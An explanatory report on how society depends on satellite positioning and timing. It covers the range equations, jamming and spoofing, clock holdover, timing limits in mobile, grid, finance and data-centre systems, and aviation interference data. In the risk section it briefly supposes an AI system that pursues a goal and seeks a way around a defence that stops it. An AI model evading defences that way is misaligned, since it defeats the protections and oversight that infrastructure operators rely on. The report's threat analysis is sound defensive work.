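# Dependence on satellite navigation and timing, and what it means for AI-enabled threats

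## How satellites supply position and time, and why one failure can reach many users

A global navigation satellite system (GNSS) is a group of satellites whose radio signals let a receiver anywhere on Earth work out its position and the time. The four in service are the United States' Global Positioning System (GPS), Russia's GLONASS, the European Union's Galileo and China's BeiDou. They supply positioning, navigation and timing (PNT). The UK government's guidance page *Positioning, Navigation and Timing* (2025) defines positioning as the ability to determine location and orientation, navigation as the ability to determine current and desired position, and timing as the ability to get and keep accurate time from a standard anywhere in the world.

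Most people never notice the timing service that satellites provide. Phone networks, broadcasters and power companies use satellite time to synchronise distant equipment, and financial firms use it to timestamp their records. For timing, a satellite receiver bought for tens of pounds can replace an atomic clock priced about a thousand times higher, according to *Satellite-derived Time and Position*, a 2018 review from the UK's Government Office for Science. That price gap explains much of the dependence. Engineers in many industries each made the same cheap and sensible choice, so aircraft, ports, phone masts and ambulances all came to rely on the same few satellites without anyone planning it.

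GPS began as a military project. By 1973 the US Navy and Air Force had so many competing satellite navigation schemes that rising costs forced them to merge the schemes. The full constellation of 24 satellites was in orbit by 1994, at a cost of more than $5 billion. President Reagan opened the system to civilians after 1983, when a Korean airliner was lost because of a navigation error. Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civil signal, which limited its accuracy to a few tens of metres. Without that degradation, the signal is accurate to a few metres. The military designers expected enemies to interfere with the signals and kept other means of navigation, but civil users generally did neither.

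### From arrival times to a position

Each satellite carries atomic clocks, which ground stations keep in line with Coordinated Universal Time, the international standard. The satellite continually broadcasts a signal containing its position and the time of sending. A receiver records when the signal arrives. Because radio waves travel at the speed of light, the receiver can use the delay to calculate its distance from the satellite.

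One distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around the satellite. A second sphere cuts the first in a circle, and a third cuts that circle at two points, one of which is usually far out in space. So three satellites would be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock. A phone has a cheap quartz clock, and whatever error that clock has goes straight into every distance the phone measures:

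measured range = true distance + speed of light × receiver clock error

Written out for a satellite at the known position (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ), the equation is

ρᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + c·b

Here ρᵢ is the measured range, x, y and z are the receiver's coordinates, c is the speed of light, and b is how far the receiver's clock is ahead of satellite time. The receiver must solve for four unknowns (x, y, z and b), so it needs four equations, one from each of four satellites. According to *Satellite-derived Time and Position*, there is then "only one position and time for which all four signals make sense".

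Light travels about 300 million metres in a second, so a timing error of one microsecond, a millionth of a second, produces a range error of about 300 metres. The effect on the receiver's calculated position depends on which clock is wrong. If the receiver's clock is off by a microsecond, all four ranges are off by the same 300 metres, and the calculation can solve for the error and remove it. If one satellite's clock is off by a microsecond, only that satellite's range is wrong, and adjusting for the receiver's clock cannot correct it. With only four satellites in view, the equations still give an answer, but it is wrong. With more than four, the ranges are inconsistent with each other, and a well-built receiver can detect this.

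Another, smaller error comes from the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere, which slows the signals unpredictably and can shift a position by several metres. The delay differs between frequencies, so receivers that use two frequencies can calculate it and correct for most of it.

The same calculation also gives accurate time, because solving for b shows the error in the receiver's clock. If the position of a rooftop timing receiver's antenna has already been surveyed, x, y and z are known and b is the only unknown, so one satellite is enough.

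### Why the signals are faint and open

A navigation satellite orbits at about 20,000 kilometres, has little power to spare, and must spread its signal across the whole face of the Earth below it. The signal is therefore weaker than the background radio noise by the time it reaches the ground. A receiver can still extract it because each satellite repeats a known code, and the receiver searches the noise for that pattern. But the signal will not pass through buildings, heavy forest or the surface of the sea, and a stronger transmission on the same or a neighbouring frequency can prevent the receiver from detecting it.

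Such a transmission need not be hostile. When the designers of GPS chose its frequencies in the 1970s, few other systems used them, but the nearby frequencies have since become crowded. The American company LightSquared, now Ligado Networks, planned a mobile network on neighbouring frequencies. In tests in 2011, the network's signals overpowered those from the satellites.

The openness of the civil signals, unlike their faintness, was a policy choice. The operators wanted anyone to be able to build and use a receiver, so they published the civil signal format, charged no fee, and kept the codes that prove a signal's origin for military users. An ordinary civil receiver will therefore accept any signal that fits the published format. Spirent Federal, which sells test equipment for navigation receivers, relays an account from the Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute,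 a research centre that works for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It describes GPS in the early 1990s as "wonderful technology with nice people". Receivers were simple radios with few signals to find, so they had to be as open as possible. They have since become networked computers, but many owners still treat them as radios and don't protect them as they would a computer. Europe has begun to add authentication to Galileo's open service, but most civil signals have carried no proof of their origin.

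### How receivers fail, and how failures spread

Jamming is radio interference that stops a receiver from picking up satellite signals. Some jamming is accidental, and some comes from people with minor personal motives. *Satellite-derived Time and Position* mentions van drivers who resent their employers' tracking and thieves who want to block the tracker in a luxury car. Because a jammer does not target a single receiver, bystanders lose their signals too.

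Spoofing is the transmission of false satellite-like signals that make a receiver report a wrong position or time. The receiver applies the range equation as usual, but to false arrival times, so it gives a wrong answer without warning. Operators usually notice quickly when they lose the signal altogether, but a plausible wrong answer can spread far into other systems before anyone notices, especially from timing equipment, which mostly runs unattended. *Positioning, Navigation, and Timing*, a web page from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within DHS, describes broadcasting mock GPS signals as now "relatively simple".

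A service can keep running for a while after it loses the satellite signal. Holdover is the period for which a local clock stays accurate enough after losing its outside reference, and it depends on how fast the clock drifts and how much error the equipment can tolerate. If a clock drifts by one microsecond a day, equipment that can tolerate an error of ten microseconds has ten days of holdover, and equipment that can tolerate only one microsecond has one day. Better clocks cost more, and manufacturers often build in a satellite receiver to avoid paying for a better clock. The buyer may not know how long the equipment would last without satellites.

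A single point of failure is a component whose loss alone stops a whole system or many systems. A common-mode failure occurs when one cause disables several systems at once, including systems meant to back each other up. For example, if two pumps share an electricity supply, the second can take over when the first breaks down, but a power cut stops both.

Arithmetic shows how much this matters. DHS (2010), in the second edition of its *Risk Lexicon*, gives the standard rule that the probability of two independent events happening together is the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose that two sources of time each fail on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both are down together on one day in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each source's failures come from a cause that hits both. They are then down together on about one day in ten thousand, a hundred times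 as often, although neither source has become any less reliable. (The figures are invented, but the effect is general.)

A shared dependence on satellite timing can be hard to spot. *Satellite-derived Time and Position* found that master clocks and some internet time services that look independent of GNSS take their time from satellite receivers. An operator who buys one of these as a backup can still be relying on the same satellites.

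### Is GPS a single point of failure?

American officials and campaigners have called GPS a single point of failure for more than a quarter of a century. The earliest version of the warning is in *Critical Foundations* (1997), the report of the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection, which President Clinton set up to study threats to infrastructure. The report warned that exclusive reliance on GPS, combined with other interdependencies, raised the potential for "single point failure" and "cascading effects". This warning was mainly about air traffic. CISA's *Report on Positioning, Navigation, and Timing (PNT) Backup and Complementary Capabilities* (2020) judged that it had come to apply to much more of the country's infrastructure.

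The modern form of the phrase spread in 2015. RNT Foundation's *DHS Helps Protect GPS* (2015) quoted Brad Parkinson, often called the father of GPS, describing the risk of disruption as "a single point of failure for much of America". The Resilient Navigation and Timing (RNT) Foundation is a charity that campaigns for a backup to GPS, particularly eLoran, a high-power, low-frequency radio system that provides position and time from the ground. Later that year, the foundation's president, Dana Goward, told the trade magazine Inside GNSS, for its article *Cryptic DHS Reorganization Plan Omits Mention of Protecting GPS*, that Caitlin Durkovich, then an assistant secretary at DHS, had called GPS a single point of failure for critical infrastructure. RNT Foundation's *Prioritizing Dangers to the United States from Threats to GPS* (2016) attributed the phrase to the department as a whole. Goward's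 2018 article in DomPrep, a publication on emergency preparedness, credited it to unnamed "officials".

Durkovich said something very close to this on the record in December 2021, after she had moved to the White House's National Security Council. She told the government's advisory board on satellite navigation that GPS was "still a significant single point of failure in our country". The foundation's president also wrote the report of her remarks, GPS World's *NSC director* (2022). In 2025 an opinion article in the Washington Examiner used the phrase again to support a federal inquiry into alternatives to GPS.

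The sourcing is therefore weaker than the repetition suggests. These accounts name only one DHS official, Durkovich, and most of them trace back to Goward or his foundation. DHS staff also gave a less alarming assessment at the time. In the slides of *GPS and Critical Infrastructure* (2015), they acknowledged that every infrastructure sector used GPS and that operators relied on it too heavily for timing, but they predicted limited effects from most disruptions and put the risk in many sectors below what "the GPS community" usually portrayed. But they also noted on the same slide that GPS had been so consistent that the department had no way to confirm what an outage would do.

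GPS is a single point of failure only for users whose systems were designed to depend on it. Losing GPS alone would not stop some important American infrastructure. According to CISA, the electric grid would keep running at reduced efficiency, because utilities benefit from precise time without making their operations depend on it. The Federal Aviation Administration keeps enough other equipment to run the national airspace safely at reduced capacity. Users can buy other sources of position and time. Where a system would stop without GPS, CISA attributes this to its owners' design choices about cost and efficiency, often made with too little information about the risk.

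Many users depend on satellite signals for position and time. CISA describes GPS as the primary source of PNT data and "in many cases, the sole source". In slides included in *Resilient PNT*, a 2026 presentation by the same foundation, British officials report that 97% of the UK's critical infrastructure depends on GNSS and that 90% of users rely on GPS.

Many modern receivers use every satellite they can find from GPS and the three other global systems. This improves coverage among tall buildings and gives substantial protection if one constellation fails, but much less against interference. All four systems send faint signals from a great distance in nearby frequency bands, so jamming, spoofing and disturbances in the ionosphere can affect them together. *Satellite-derived Time and Position* expected the extra constellations to improve performance but not to be "revolutionary", because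 interference would remain a problem.

GPS users can count on a second constellation, such as Galileo or BeiDou, in only one of CISA's three planning scenarios. In the first, interference makes signals unavailable or unreliable in a limited area for a limited time. In the second, an event such as a geomagnetic storm makes GPS and the other systems unusable nationwide for days. In the third, GPS signals are lost and nobody can say when they will return. Users can rely on another constellation in this third scenario, but only if the problem is confined to GPS and their receivers can use the other signals. CISA adds that a foreign system has its own risks, since someone could compromise its signal, deliberately or by accident.

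"Common-mode failure" is therefore the more accurate term for the danger, and it should refer to satellite navigation as a whole rather than to GPS. The term still applies when systems have alternatives, as many do, and it draws attention to whether those alternatives are really separate. Operators often don't know, because they may not have traced where their backups get their time.

### Risk, and the two meanings of "AI adversary"

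Knowing that a failure could reach many users does not settle how much anyone should worry about it. For that, security planners commonly use a simple formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Risk is threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence. Threat is the probability that a harmful event happens, vulnerability is the probability that it does damage if it happens, and consequence is the size of the damage. RNT Foundation gives the example of a hurricane. If a storm of the worst category reaches New Orleans once every five years, has a 50% chance of breaching the levees each time, and causes $5 billion of damage when it does, the risk is 0.2 × 0.5 × $5 billion, or $500 million a year.

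Storms do not choose their targets. For a deliberate attack, analysts split the first term:

malicious threat = intent × capability

Because the terms are multiplied together, the risk is zero if any one of them is zero. *Resilient PNT* gives the example of Martians who badly want to kill everyone on Earth and could easily do so if they arrived. The risk is still zero because they have no spaceships, which makes their capability zero.

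The formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence as if they were independent, which they are not when an opponent can adapt. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) endorsed a looser version, in which risk is some function of the three, as a suitable way to break the problem down. DHS uses the term "threat shifting" for attackers changing their timing, target or method in response to a defence. Reducing one site's vulnerability may therefore raise the threat to its neighbour. The inputs can also be subjective. Nobody can observe intent directly, and the foundation's own model of threats to GPS multiplies expert scores from one to five. The foundation warns that the resulting products are meaningful only in comparison with each other.

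Planners therefore tend to write down their assumptions before calculating anything. A threat model is an account of who might attack, their ability and intent, and the harm that would follow. British risk planning also uses a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes.

A threat model that includes artificial intelligence has to specify which of two meanings of "AI adversary" it uses. The first is a person or state using AI to cause harm. This meaning fits existing vocabulary. The *Risk Lexicon* from DHS defines an adversary as an individual, group, organisation or government that carries out harmful activities or intends to. Using an AI tool doesn't change who the adversary is, but it may make them more capable, so it is useful to assess how much more capable and at which tasks.

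The second is an AI system that itself acts harmfully. The lexicon's definition of an adversary doesn't cover such a system, because it is not an individual in the lexicon's sense, nor a group, an organisation or a government. It can still count as a threat, which the lexicon defines to include any "entity" or "action" with the potential to do harm. The term "intent" is harder to apply because people dispute whether an AI system can intend anything, and infrastructure operators cannot wait for that dispute to be settled.

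For hazards other than deliberate attacks, the lexicon has analysts estimate the likelihood that the hazard will occur, without considering motive. Analysts could similarly estimate how often a given AI system, with given access, takes harmful actions. However, this method was made for hazards such as storms and breakdowns, and an AI system pursuing a goal, unlike a storm, might look for a way around a defense that stops it.

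## What depends on satellite time

Vulnerability is often the vaguest term in the risk formula, but for timing, engineers can calculate much of it from holdover, which is how long a clock stays accurate enough after losing the satellite signal. Vulnerability to losing position is harder to assess. CISA found position and navigation needs too varied for a single national specification, whereas a time source accurate to between 65 and 240 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) would satisfy every critical infrastructure user in the United States.

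Most users need far less accuracy than that. Published limits on timing error range from about one microsecond for some instruments on the electricity grid to one second for trades that people agree by voice.

### How long a clock lasts without the satellites

Equipment that takes its time from satellites usually also contains an oscillator: a quartz crystal in cheaper models, a rubidium or caesium atomic clock in expensive ones. While the signal is good, the receiver keeps correcting the oscillator. When the signal disappears, the corrections stop and the error grows:

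time error = initial offset + frequency error × elapsed time + ½ × drift × time²

The initial offset is how far the clock was from true time when the corrections stopped. The frequency error is the fraction by which the clock runs fast or slow. An error of 10⁻¹¹ is one part in a hundred billion, or one second in about 3,200 years. Drift is how quickly the frequency error changes, for example as a crystal ages.

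Take a clock that starts exactly right, has a frequency error of 10⁻¹¹ and doesn't drift. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the clock gains

10⁻¹¹ × 86,400 s = 8.64 × 10⁻⁷ s, or about 0.86 microseconds a day.

If the equipment can tolerate an error of 1.5 microseconds, a clock that drifts by 0.864 microseconds a day stays within that limit for 1.5 ÷ 0.864 ≈ 1.7 days, or about 42 hours. A clock that was already 0.1 microseconds fast when the signal disappeared would have about three hours less.

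Drift matters more the longer the outage lasts, because its effect grows with the square of the time. Suppose that the same clock's frequency error also grows by 10⁻¹¹ every day. The third term then adds about 0.43 microseconds after one day, but 21 microseconds after seven. The clock passes the 1.5-microsecond limit after 1.1 days, and after a week it is 27 microseconds fast, where the steady clock would be 6. (The drift figure is only an illustration. Real clocks also respond to temperature and have random noise.)

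Both of these are good clocks. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of one part in a million would exceed the same limit in a second and a half.

### Mobile networks

A mobile network has to keep the signals that phones send separate from the signals they receive. Frequency division duplex (FDD) puts the two on different frequencies. Time division duplex (TDD) alternates between them on one frequency, switching every few milliseconds. According to CEPT, the association of European postal and telecoms regulators, FDD needs only an accurate frequency, but TDD base stations must also start each turn at the same moment. If one base station starts late, it is still transmitting when its neighbour should be receiving, and it drowns out the much weaker signals from phones.

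The masts can belong to different companies. WirelessMoves' *5G TDD Inter-Operator Network Synchronization* (2020), a mobile technology blog post, explains that operators on adjacent channels in a main European 5G band need to use the same pattern of turns for sending and receiving, and start it at the same time. European regulators recommend synchronizing the start to within ±1.5 microseconds.

The figure comes from 3GPP, the mobile industry's standards body, which requires cells to be synchronised to within 3 microseconds of each other at the antenna. 3G4G's *5G Synchronisation Requirements* (2018), relaying a presentation by the equipment maker Ericsson, translates this into plus or minus 1.5 microseconds across a network, since one clock may be early and its neighbour late. The ITU-T, the standards arm of the United Nations telecoms agency, sets the same limit in its Class 4 for timing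 accuracy. *ITU-T G.8271 (General) One-Page Summary*, by the test equipment maker Calnex, lists 4G and 5G TDD in that class. Billing and alarms are in the loosest class, at half a second. CISA expected that 5G might need about 240 nanoseconds. The basic 5G requirement stayed at the 4G figure, though some services need tighter timing.

Masts only need to be synchronized with each other for this, not set to the correct time of day, but Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) is the easiest reference for them all to share. The 3GPP text in iTecSpec's *9 Synchronization* requires a reference traceable to UTC only where a group of TDD base stations is not isolated from others.

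Networks therefore start from a clock much more accurate than 1.5 microseconds. This master clock usually takes its time from satellites. Calnex's *ITU-T G.8272 (PRTC) One-Page Summary* lists limits of 100 nanoseconds from UTC for one class of master clock and 40 nanoseconds for a better one. That leaves most of the 1.5 microseconds for errors between the master clock and the antenna, and for holdover.

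The most detailed account of what would happen next is an American report, *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, for which O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues (2019) asked specialists what a 30-day loss of GPS would do to telecoms. The specialists agreed that most mobile equipment would run normally for about 24 hours. After 48 hours, they expected phones to start losing their connection when moving from one mast to the next, because a handover requires the masts' clocks to match. Calls would drop, video would lose frames and data would slow down. Eventually, only people who stood still would have much chance of keeping a connection. One specialist expected complete failure after about two weeks, while several thought that some service, probably voice and text, would survive the month.

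These estimates are opinions about an event that has never happened. O'Connor and colleagues interviewed 21 people, and the largest group came from companies that make and sell timing equipment. Every current network operator employee they approached declined or did not reply, and only seven interviewees offered a view of how an outage would unfold. The estimates also describe 4G networks that mostly used FDD. Since 5G relies much more on TDD, the estimate of a day of normal service may now be optimistic.

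A base station that loses satellite time normally falls back on its own oscillator, sometimes with a second supply of time through the network's cables. The second supply may matter more than a better oscillator. O'Connor and colleagues reproduced a 2010 table by Curry estimating how long different combinations would last. With a high-grade rubidium clock, an FDD base station would be unaffected for three weeks, but a TDD station's service might degrade within three hours and would fail within three days. A TDD station with a good quartz oscillator and time from the network would keep going indefinitely. That assumes the network still has accurate time to send, and O'Connor and colleagues note that this time always comes originally from GPS.

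Fixed-line networks are much safer if satellite time is lost because their central sites have better clocks. Caesium clocks can keep these networks running for well over 30 days, and 62% of the specialists who answered questions about an outage expected it to have little effect on fixed-line networks.

British estimates for mobile networks are more reassuring. London Economics (2023), in *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS*, estimated that a seven-day outage would cause no loss to mobile or fixed-line telecoms. It carried this result over from its 2017 study of a five-day outage, assuming that a sector able to withstand five days could withstand seven. The 2017 study predates 5G in Britain, which launched in 2019, so the American estimate, though weak, is the better guide to a modern TDD network. London Economics listed the loss as unknown for TETRA, a radio system that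 emergency services use.

### Electricity grids

Alternating current completes 50 or 60 cycles a second, but the peaks do not arrive everywhere at the same time. The phase difference between two places helps engineers work out how power is flowing between them and whether the grid is under strain. Phasor measurement units record the phase at many sites, and engineers use satellite time to line up the readings. On a 50-hertz grid, a full cycle of 360 degrees takes 20 milliseconds, so a clock error of one microsecond shifts the measured angle by 0.018 degrees.

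CISA gives one microsecond as the requirement for these units, a figure it took from earlier studies rather than from a rule that utilities must meet. It added that utilities were "not currently" using the units for operations.

If satellite time failed, engineers' view of the whole power grid would degrade first. Readings from distant sites would no longer be aligned in time, and engineers would find it harder to reconstruct the order of events after a fault. Power would still flow, because generators synchronize to the grid's own voltage rather than to a satellite clock. Control rooms would rely on local measurements of voltage, current and frequency, which do not need microsecond timing. CISA considers this independence from precise time a good model for other industries.

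*6G Resilience* (Alves, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025), a white paper on future mobile networks, is more pessimistic, stating that misaligned phase angles may lead to instability or outages. A real misalignment in the power supply can cause both, but a clock error misaligns only the measurements, which is much less serious unless automatic equipment acts on them. CISA's reassurance dates from 2020 and depends on utilities keeping phasor measurements separate from automatic controls. If a utility has since connected them, it has created the dependence that CISA praised the industry for avoiding. London Economics did not estimate the loss to the energy sector, but it did not find that there would be none.

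### Finance

Trading firms need accurate clocks mainly for their records. Thousands of orders can reach an exchange in a second, and a regulator who suspects manipulation needs to know which came first. If two firms' clocks disagree by more than the gap between their orders, the records can show the wrong sequence.

This is the sector with the clearest legal limits. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1155 supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025) sets them according to the speed of trading:

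- High-frequency traders, and venues whose systems acknowledge an order within a millisecond, must stay within 100 microseconds of UTC.
- Slower venues must stay within one millisecond.
- Trades that people negotiate or agree by voice need only be within one second.

The EU's clock rules have applied since 2 March 2026, according to *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ*, a notice from the law firm A&O Shearman. They also require the fastest firms to record times in steps of 0.1 microseconds or finer. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's handbook contains a version of the EU's earlier rule, with the same 100-microsecond limit but steps of one microsecond. CISA lists 50 microseconds as a regulatory requirement for American finance, but its table does not name the rule.

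European firms may take UTC from satellites if they remove any offset. ITU-T's *Considerations on the use of GNSS as a primary time reference* (2020) explains that GPS time does not include the leap seconds that keep UTC in step with the Earth's rotation. By 2017 the two were 18 seconds apart. A firm that forgot the correction would exceed the 100-microsecond limit by a factor of 180,000, even with a good signal.

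Trading can continue when the satellite signal is lost. The firm's ability to prove when its trades happened degrades first, and a firm breaks the law if its clock drifts past the legal limit. The usual fallback is a good oscillator. London Economics found that a seven-day outage would cause no loss to UK finance because high-frequency traders and exchanges own equipment that can keep time for long periods without an outside source.

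Alves and colleagues correctly warn that even milliseconds of drift can disrupt trading, but their warning is little guide to how likely such drift is. The steady clock in the holdover example would take more than three years to drift by one millisecond.

### Data centres

Computers in a data centre use timestamps to work out which of two changes to a customer's record came later, whether a login has expired, or which server failed first. The accuracy they need depends on the software, so there is no common limit like the phone networks' 1.5 microseconds. A login system may tolerate errors of seconds or minutes, but a database that keeps copies in several cities and orders its transactions by clock may need accuracy of milliseconds or better. The nearest official figure applies only to firms that publish or consolidate trading data, which the European Commission requires to keep their clocks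 within one millisecond of UTC.

What fails first also depends on the software. Some databases keep a running estimate of how wrong their clocks might be and wait that long before confirming a transaction. As the clocks drift apart, these databases slow down but keep their records in order. A simpler database may keep whichever change has the later timestamp. If the clocks differ, it can discard the newer change without reporting an error.

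Data centres that lose satellite time normally fall back on their own time servers, which contain oscillators and pass time to all the other machines. Computers in one building can stay closely aligned with each other even as they drift away from UTC together, so problems arise mainly when separate sites have to agree on the time. If the clocks at two sites have frequency errors of 10⁻¹¹ in opposite directions, they take about 19 months to drift a millisecond apart. With errors of one part in a million, they take just over eight minutes.

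There is little evidence on actual data centres. CISA counts information technology among the industries that rely heavily on satellite services but lists no timing requirement for it, and neither O'Connor and colleagues nor London Economics treated data centres as a separate sector.

### Why the sectors differ

London Economics credits the resilience of UK finance to good clocks. The limits matter at least as much. Here is how long the clock from the holdover example would last in different jobs, first with a constant frequency error of 10⁻¹¹ and then with the error growing by another 10⁻¹¹ each day:

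| Limit | Who has to meet it | Steady clock | Drifting clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | Phasor measurement units, according to CISA | 1.2 days | 0.8 days |
| 1.5 microseconds | TDD mobile networks | 1.7 days | 1.1 days |
| 100 microseconds | High-frequency traders in the EU | 116 days | 14 days |
| 1 millisecond | Slower EU trading venues | 3.2 years | 47 days |

After the seven days that London Economics modelled, the clock has drifted by 27 microseconds. That is eighteen times the limit for a phone mast but only about a quarter of the limit for a high-frequency trader, so an exchange could use the same clock as a phone company and stay within its limit all week.

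The exchange can also afford better clocks because it has only a few sites to equip. A national mobile network has tens of thousands of masts, so spending an extra thousand pounds per clock would cost it tens of millions. O'Connor and colleagues found that the quality of holdover equipment at masts varies with its age, the company's appetite for risk and the importance of the area, so a city centre may have better clocks than a desert.

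Regulation adds to the difference. The EU's accuracy limit for trading firms' clocks has no exception for satellite outages, although the rules do not specify how many days of holdover a firm must have. A firm that wants to keep trading legally through an outage therefore has to pay for a clock that stays within the limit without the satellite signal. A phone company with poor holdover mostly risks frustrating its customers.

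Utilities did not have to buy their way out of the problem with better clocks, because the grid can run without precise time.

### Why a wrong time can be worse than no time

All these holdover figures apply only if the clock stops following the satellites as soon as the signal goes bad. The clock does this automatically when its receiver loses the signal altogether.

A receiver that picks up a plausible false signal keeps correcting the oscillator to match it, and each correction moves a good clock further towards the wrong time. Even an expensive atomic clock gives little protection if the equipment is still adjusting it to a bad reference. Satellites have also broadcast the wrong time by accident, so this can happen without an attacker.

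The damage can outlast the false signal. Suppose an engineer finds the problem and disconnects the receiver when the clock is already 2 microseconds out. That initial offset in the holdover equation already exceeds the phone networks' 1.5-microsecond limit, so the equipment has no holdover. The false signal may also have steered the oscillator to the wrong frequency. If that left a frequency error of 10⁻¹⁰, the clock would gain another 8.6 microseconds every day after the disconnection.

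The consequences of losing satellite time or receiving false time depend on what the time is used for. A base station that detects a timing failure can stop transmitting before it interferes with others, but one with an undetected error will keep transmitting at the wrong moments and may disrupt a neighbour whose clock is correct. A trading firm that loses its signal can mark its later records as doubtful, but if its time was false, it may not know which records to doubt. EU rules require an annual check of the timing system, but that check might not reveal an error that lasted an afternoon. On the power grid, missing phasor data leaves a gap on an engineer's screen, while false data can look like a real change in power flow.

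Some false times are no worse than an outage. An error of a few microseconds makes no difference to a system that can tolerate a millisecond, and an isolated group of phone masts can work normally if their clocks are all wrong by the same amount.

A timing receiver at a surveyed position has some protection, because it needs only one satellite and can compare the times from several. The ITU-T's technical report describes checks that reject a satellite whose time differs from the rest. These checks work well against a single faulty satellite, but much less well when false signals are consistent with each other, because the receiver then has no outlier to reject.

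Fallbacks can spread the error too. Alves and colleagues discuss having a base station that has lost its satellite signal take the time from the nearest one that still has it. If that second station's signal is false, the first replaces an accurate clock in holdover with a wrong one, so Alves and colleagues want interference detection and integrity checks built into the design.

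## The record of jamming and spoofing against aircraft and ships

Aircraft and ships use the satellites mostly for position, while phone networks and power grids use them mostly for time. Aircraft and ships also meet interference far more often than a rooftop antenna in a quiet city does, because their routes cross regions where armed forces jam and spoof the signals. Their equipment keeps running on a false position, much as a phone mast keeps running on a false time.

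### What a flight crew loses

Several systems on an airliner, besides the moving map, use the position from its satellite receivers. The flight management computer uses it to follow the planned route. The terrain awareness and warning system compares it with a stored map of the land and sounds an alarm when the aircraft is heading for high ground. ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast) transmits it about every second to controllers and other aircraft. At many airports, pilots also line up with the runway using required navigation performance (RNP) procedures, in which the aircraft, usually using satellite signals, follows a precisely defined path and checks its own accuracy.

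The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the most detailed official account of how jamming and spoofing affect aircraft in *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin it revised in July. Crews normally notice jamming at once but find spoofing harder to recognise, and EASA considers spoofing the greater safety risk. During spoofing, the displayed position moves away from the true one, the clock may be wrong, and the aircraft may turn off its cleared route. The terrain warning system may also sound a "pull up" alarm when no ground is near. Pilots train to obey that alarm immediately, and some have responded to false ones with steep climbs that controllers did not expect.

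Some receivers don't recover from interference even after the aircraft leaves the affected area, so a crew may discover much later that it cannot fly a satellite-based approach at its destination.

Crews then fall back on older equipment. The instrument landing system (ILS) uses radio beams to guide them down to a runway. Other ground beacons give the aircraft's distance (DME) or direction (VOR) from a known point. Controllers who can see the aircraft on radar can give the crew headings to steer (vectoring). Airliners also carry inertial systems, which work out position from the aircraft's accelerations and turns.

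Radio jamming does not affect an inertial system, but the system's error grows with time, as a clock's does in holdover. To limit that growth, many aircraft correct the inertial position with the satellite one. A false satellite position can therefore corrupt the backup, and EASA (2026) lists errors in these blended positions among the symptoms of spoofing. Ground beacons depend on the satellites less directly. Specially equipped aircraft check the beacons' calibration, and EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, reports that very severe interference has disrupted this work. These are small examples of common-mode failure. EASA asks airlines to check, before flying into an affected area, that the substitute for any broken system does not itself rely on GNSS.

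In *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, an article for EASA's online community of pilots and operators, Franklin (2026) stresses that an aircraft stays fully controllable during jamming or spoofing and that the main effect is a heavier workload. Pilots have to cross-check their instruments, change procedure and talk to controllers, often without knowing whether the fault is in their own aircraft or affects the whole area. EASA has not classed the problem as an "unsafe condition", a finding that would let it order compulsory changes, but it has kept that option open.

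### How many flights it affects

The published totals come from reports that people file and from the ADS-B broadcasts that aircraft make throughout a flight. The best-known total comes from a regional safety report by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) breaks down that total and gives the GPS Spoofing Workgroup's estimate of spoofed flights. The article attributes the workgroup to ICAO, but OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for pilots and flight dispatchers, set it up.

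Other totals cover single regions. PoliticsHome's *Losing the plot* cites a total for the Baltic from GPSJAM.org, a website that uses aircraft broadcasts to map interference. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, cites a total for the Gulf. Governments around the Baltic have used a much larger figure in their complaints about Russia.

| Total | Place and period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 36,253 events | ICAO's regional data, January 2023 to September 2024 | Reports of jamming (25,756) and spoofing (10,497) |
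| About 41,000 flights | The workgroup's estimate, 15 July to 15 August 2024 | Flights that met spoofing |
| More than 46,000 aircraft | Baltic region, August 2023 to March 2024 | Aircraft that experienced interference |
| Roughly 122,000 flights | Baltic region, early 2025 | "Affected" flights |
| More than 700 flights | Gulf air corridors, up to March 2026 | Flights with suspected spoofing |

ICAO's total works out at 0.77 events per 1,000 flights, but it includes only reported events. The workgroup estimated that spoofing alone affected 41,000 flights in a month. ICAO's 10,497 spoofing reports over 21 months average 500 a month, or about one for every 80 flights in the workgroup's estimate. Even if all the reports had come from that one month, they would equal only about a quarter of the estimate. The two datasets do not cover the same airspace, so this isn't a true reporting rate, but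 it suggests that most encounters never reach a safety database.

The Baltic figures are evidence of a steep rise only if both counts used the same boundaries and the same definition of "affected". GPSJAM's count comes to nearly 6,000 aircraft a month, while the governments' figure of 122,000 over four months comes to about 30,000 a month. The governments' figure is usually published without its boundaries or its definition of "affected", and it could count a flight that lost its signal for a minute the same as one that lost it for an hour.

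EASA has published its method. Each aircraft's ADS-B broadcast includes a grade for the quality of its position, from 11 (accurate to within 7.5 metres) down to 0 (uncertain by more than 20 nautical miles, or 37 kilometres). EASA treats grade 7 as the border between good and bad. It looks for several aircraft with bad grades in the same area, and counts an aircraft only if it broadcast good grades for long enough earlier in the flight, which helps to exclude faulty equipment. The day's score for a region is

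exposure = aircraft with a bad grade ÷ all aircraft that day

EASA then averages the score over 7 and 30 days. To find spoofing, it also looks for aircraft whose successive positions imply an impossible speed.

This method does not depend on anyone filling in a form, but it ranks regions by persistent exposure and does not give a total number of flights. For the 30 days to 25 November 2026, EASA listed 49 flight information regions, the blocks into which states divide airspace for control. Ankara came first, followed by Yangon and Lahore. EASA marked ten of the regions for spoofing.

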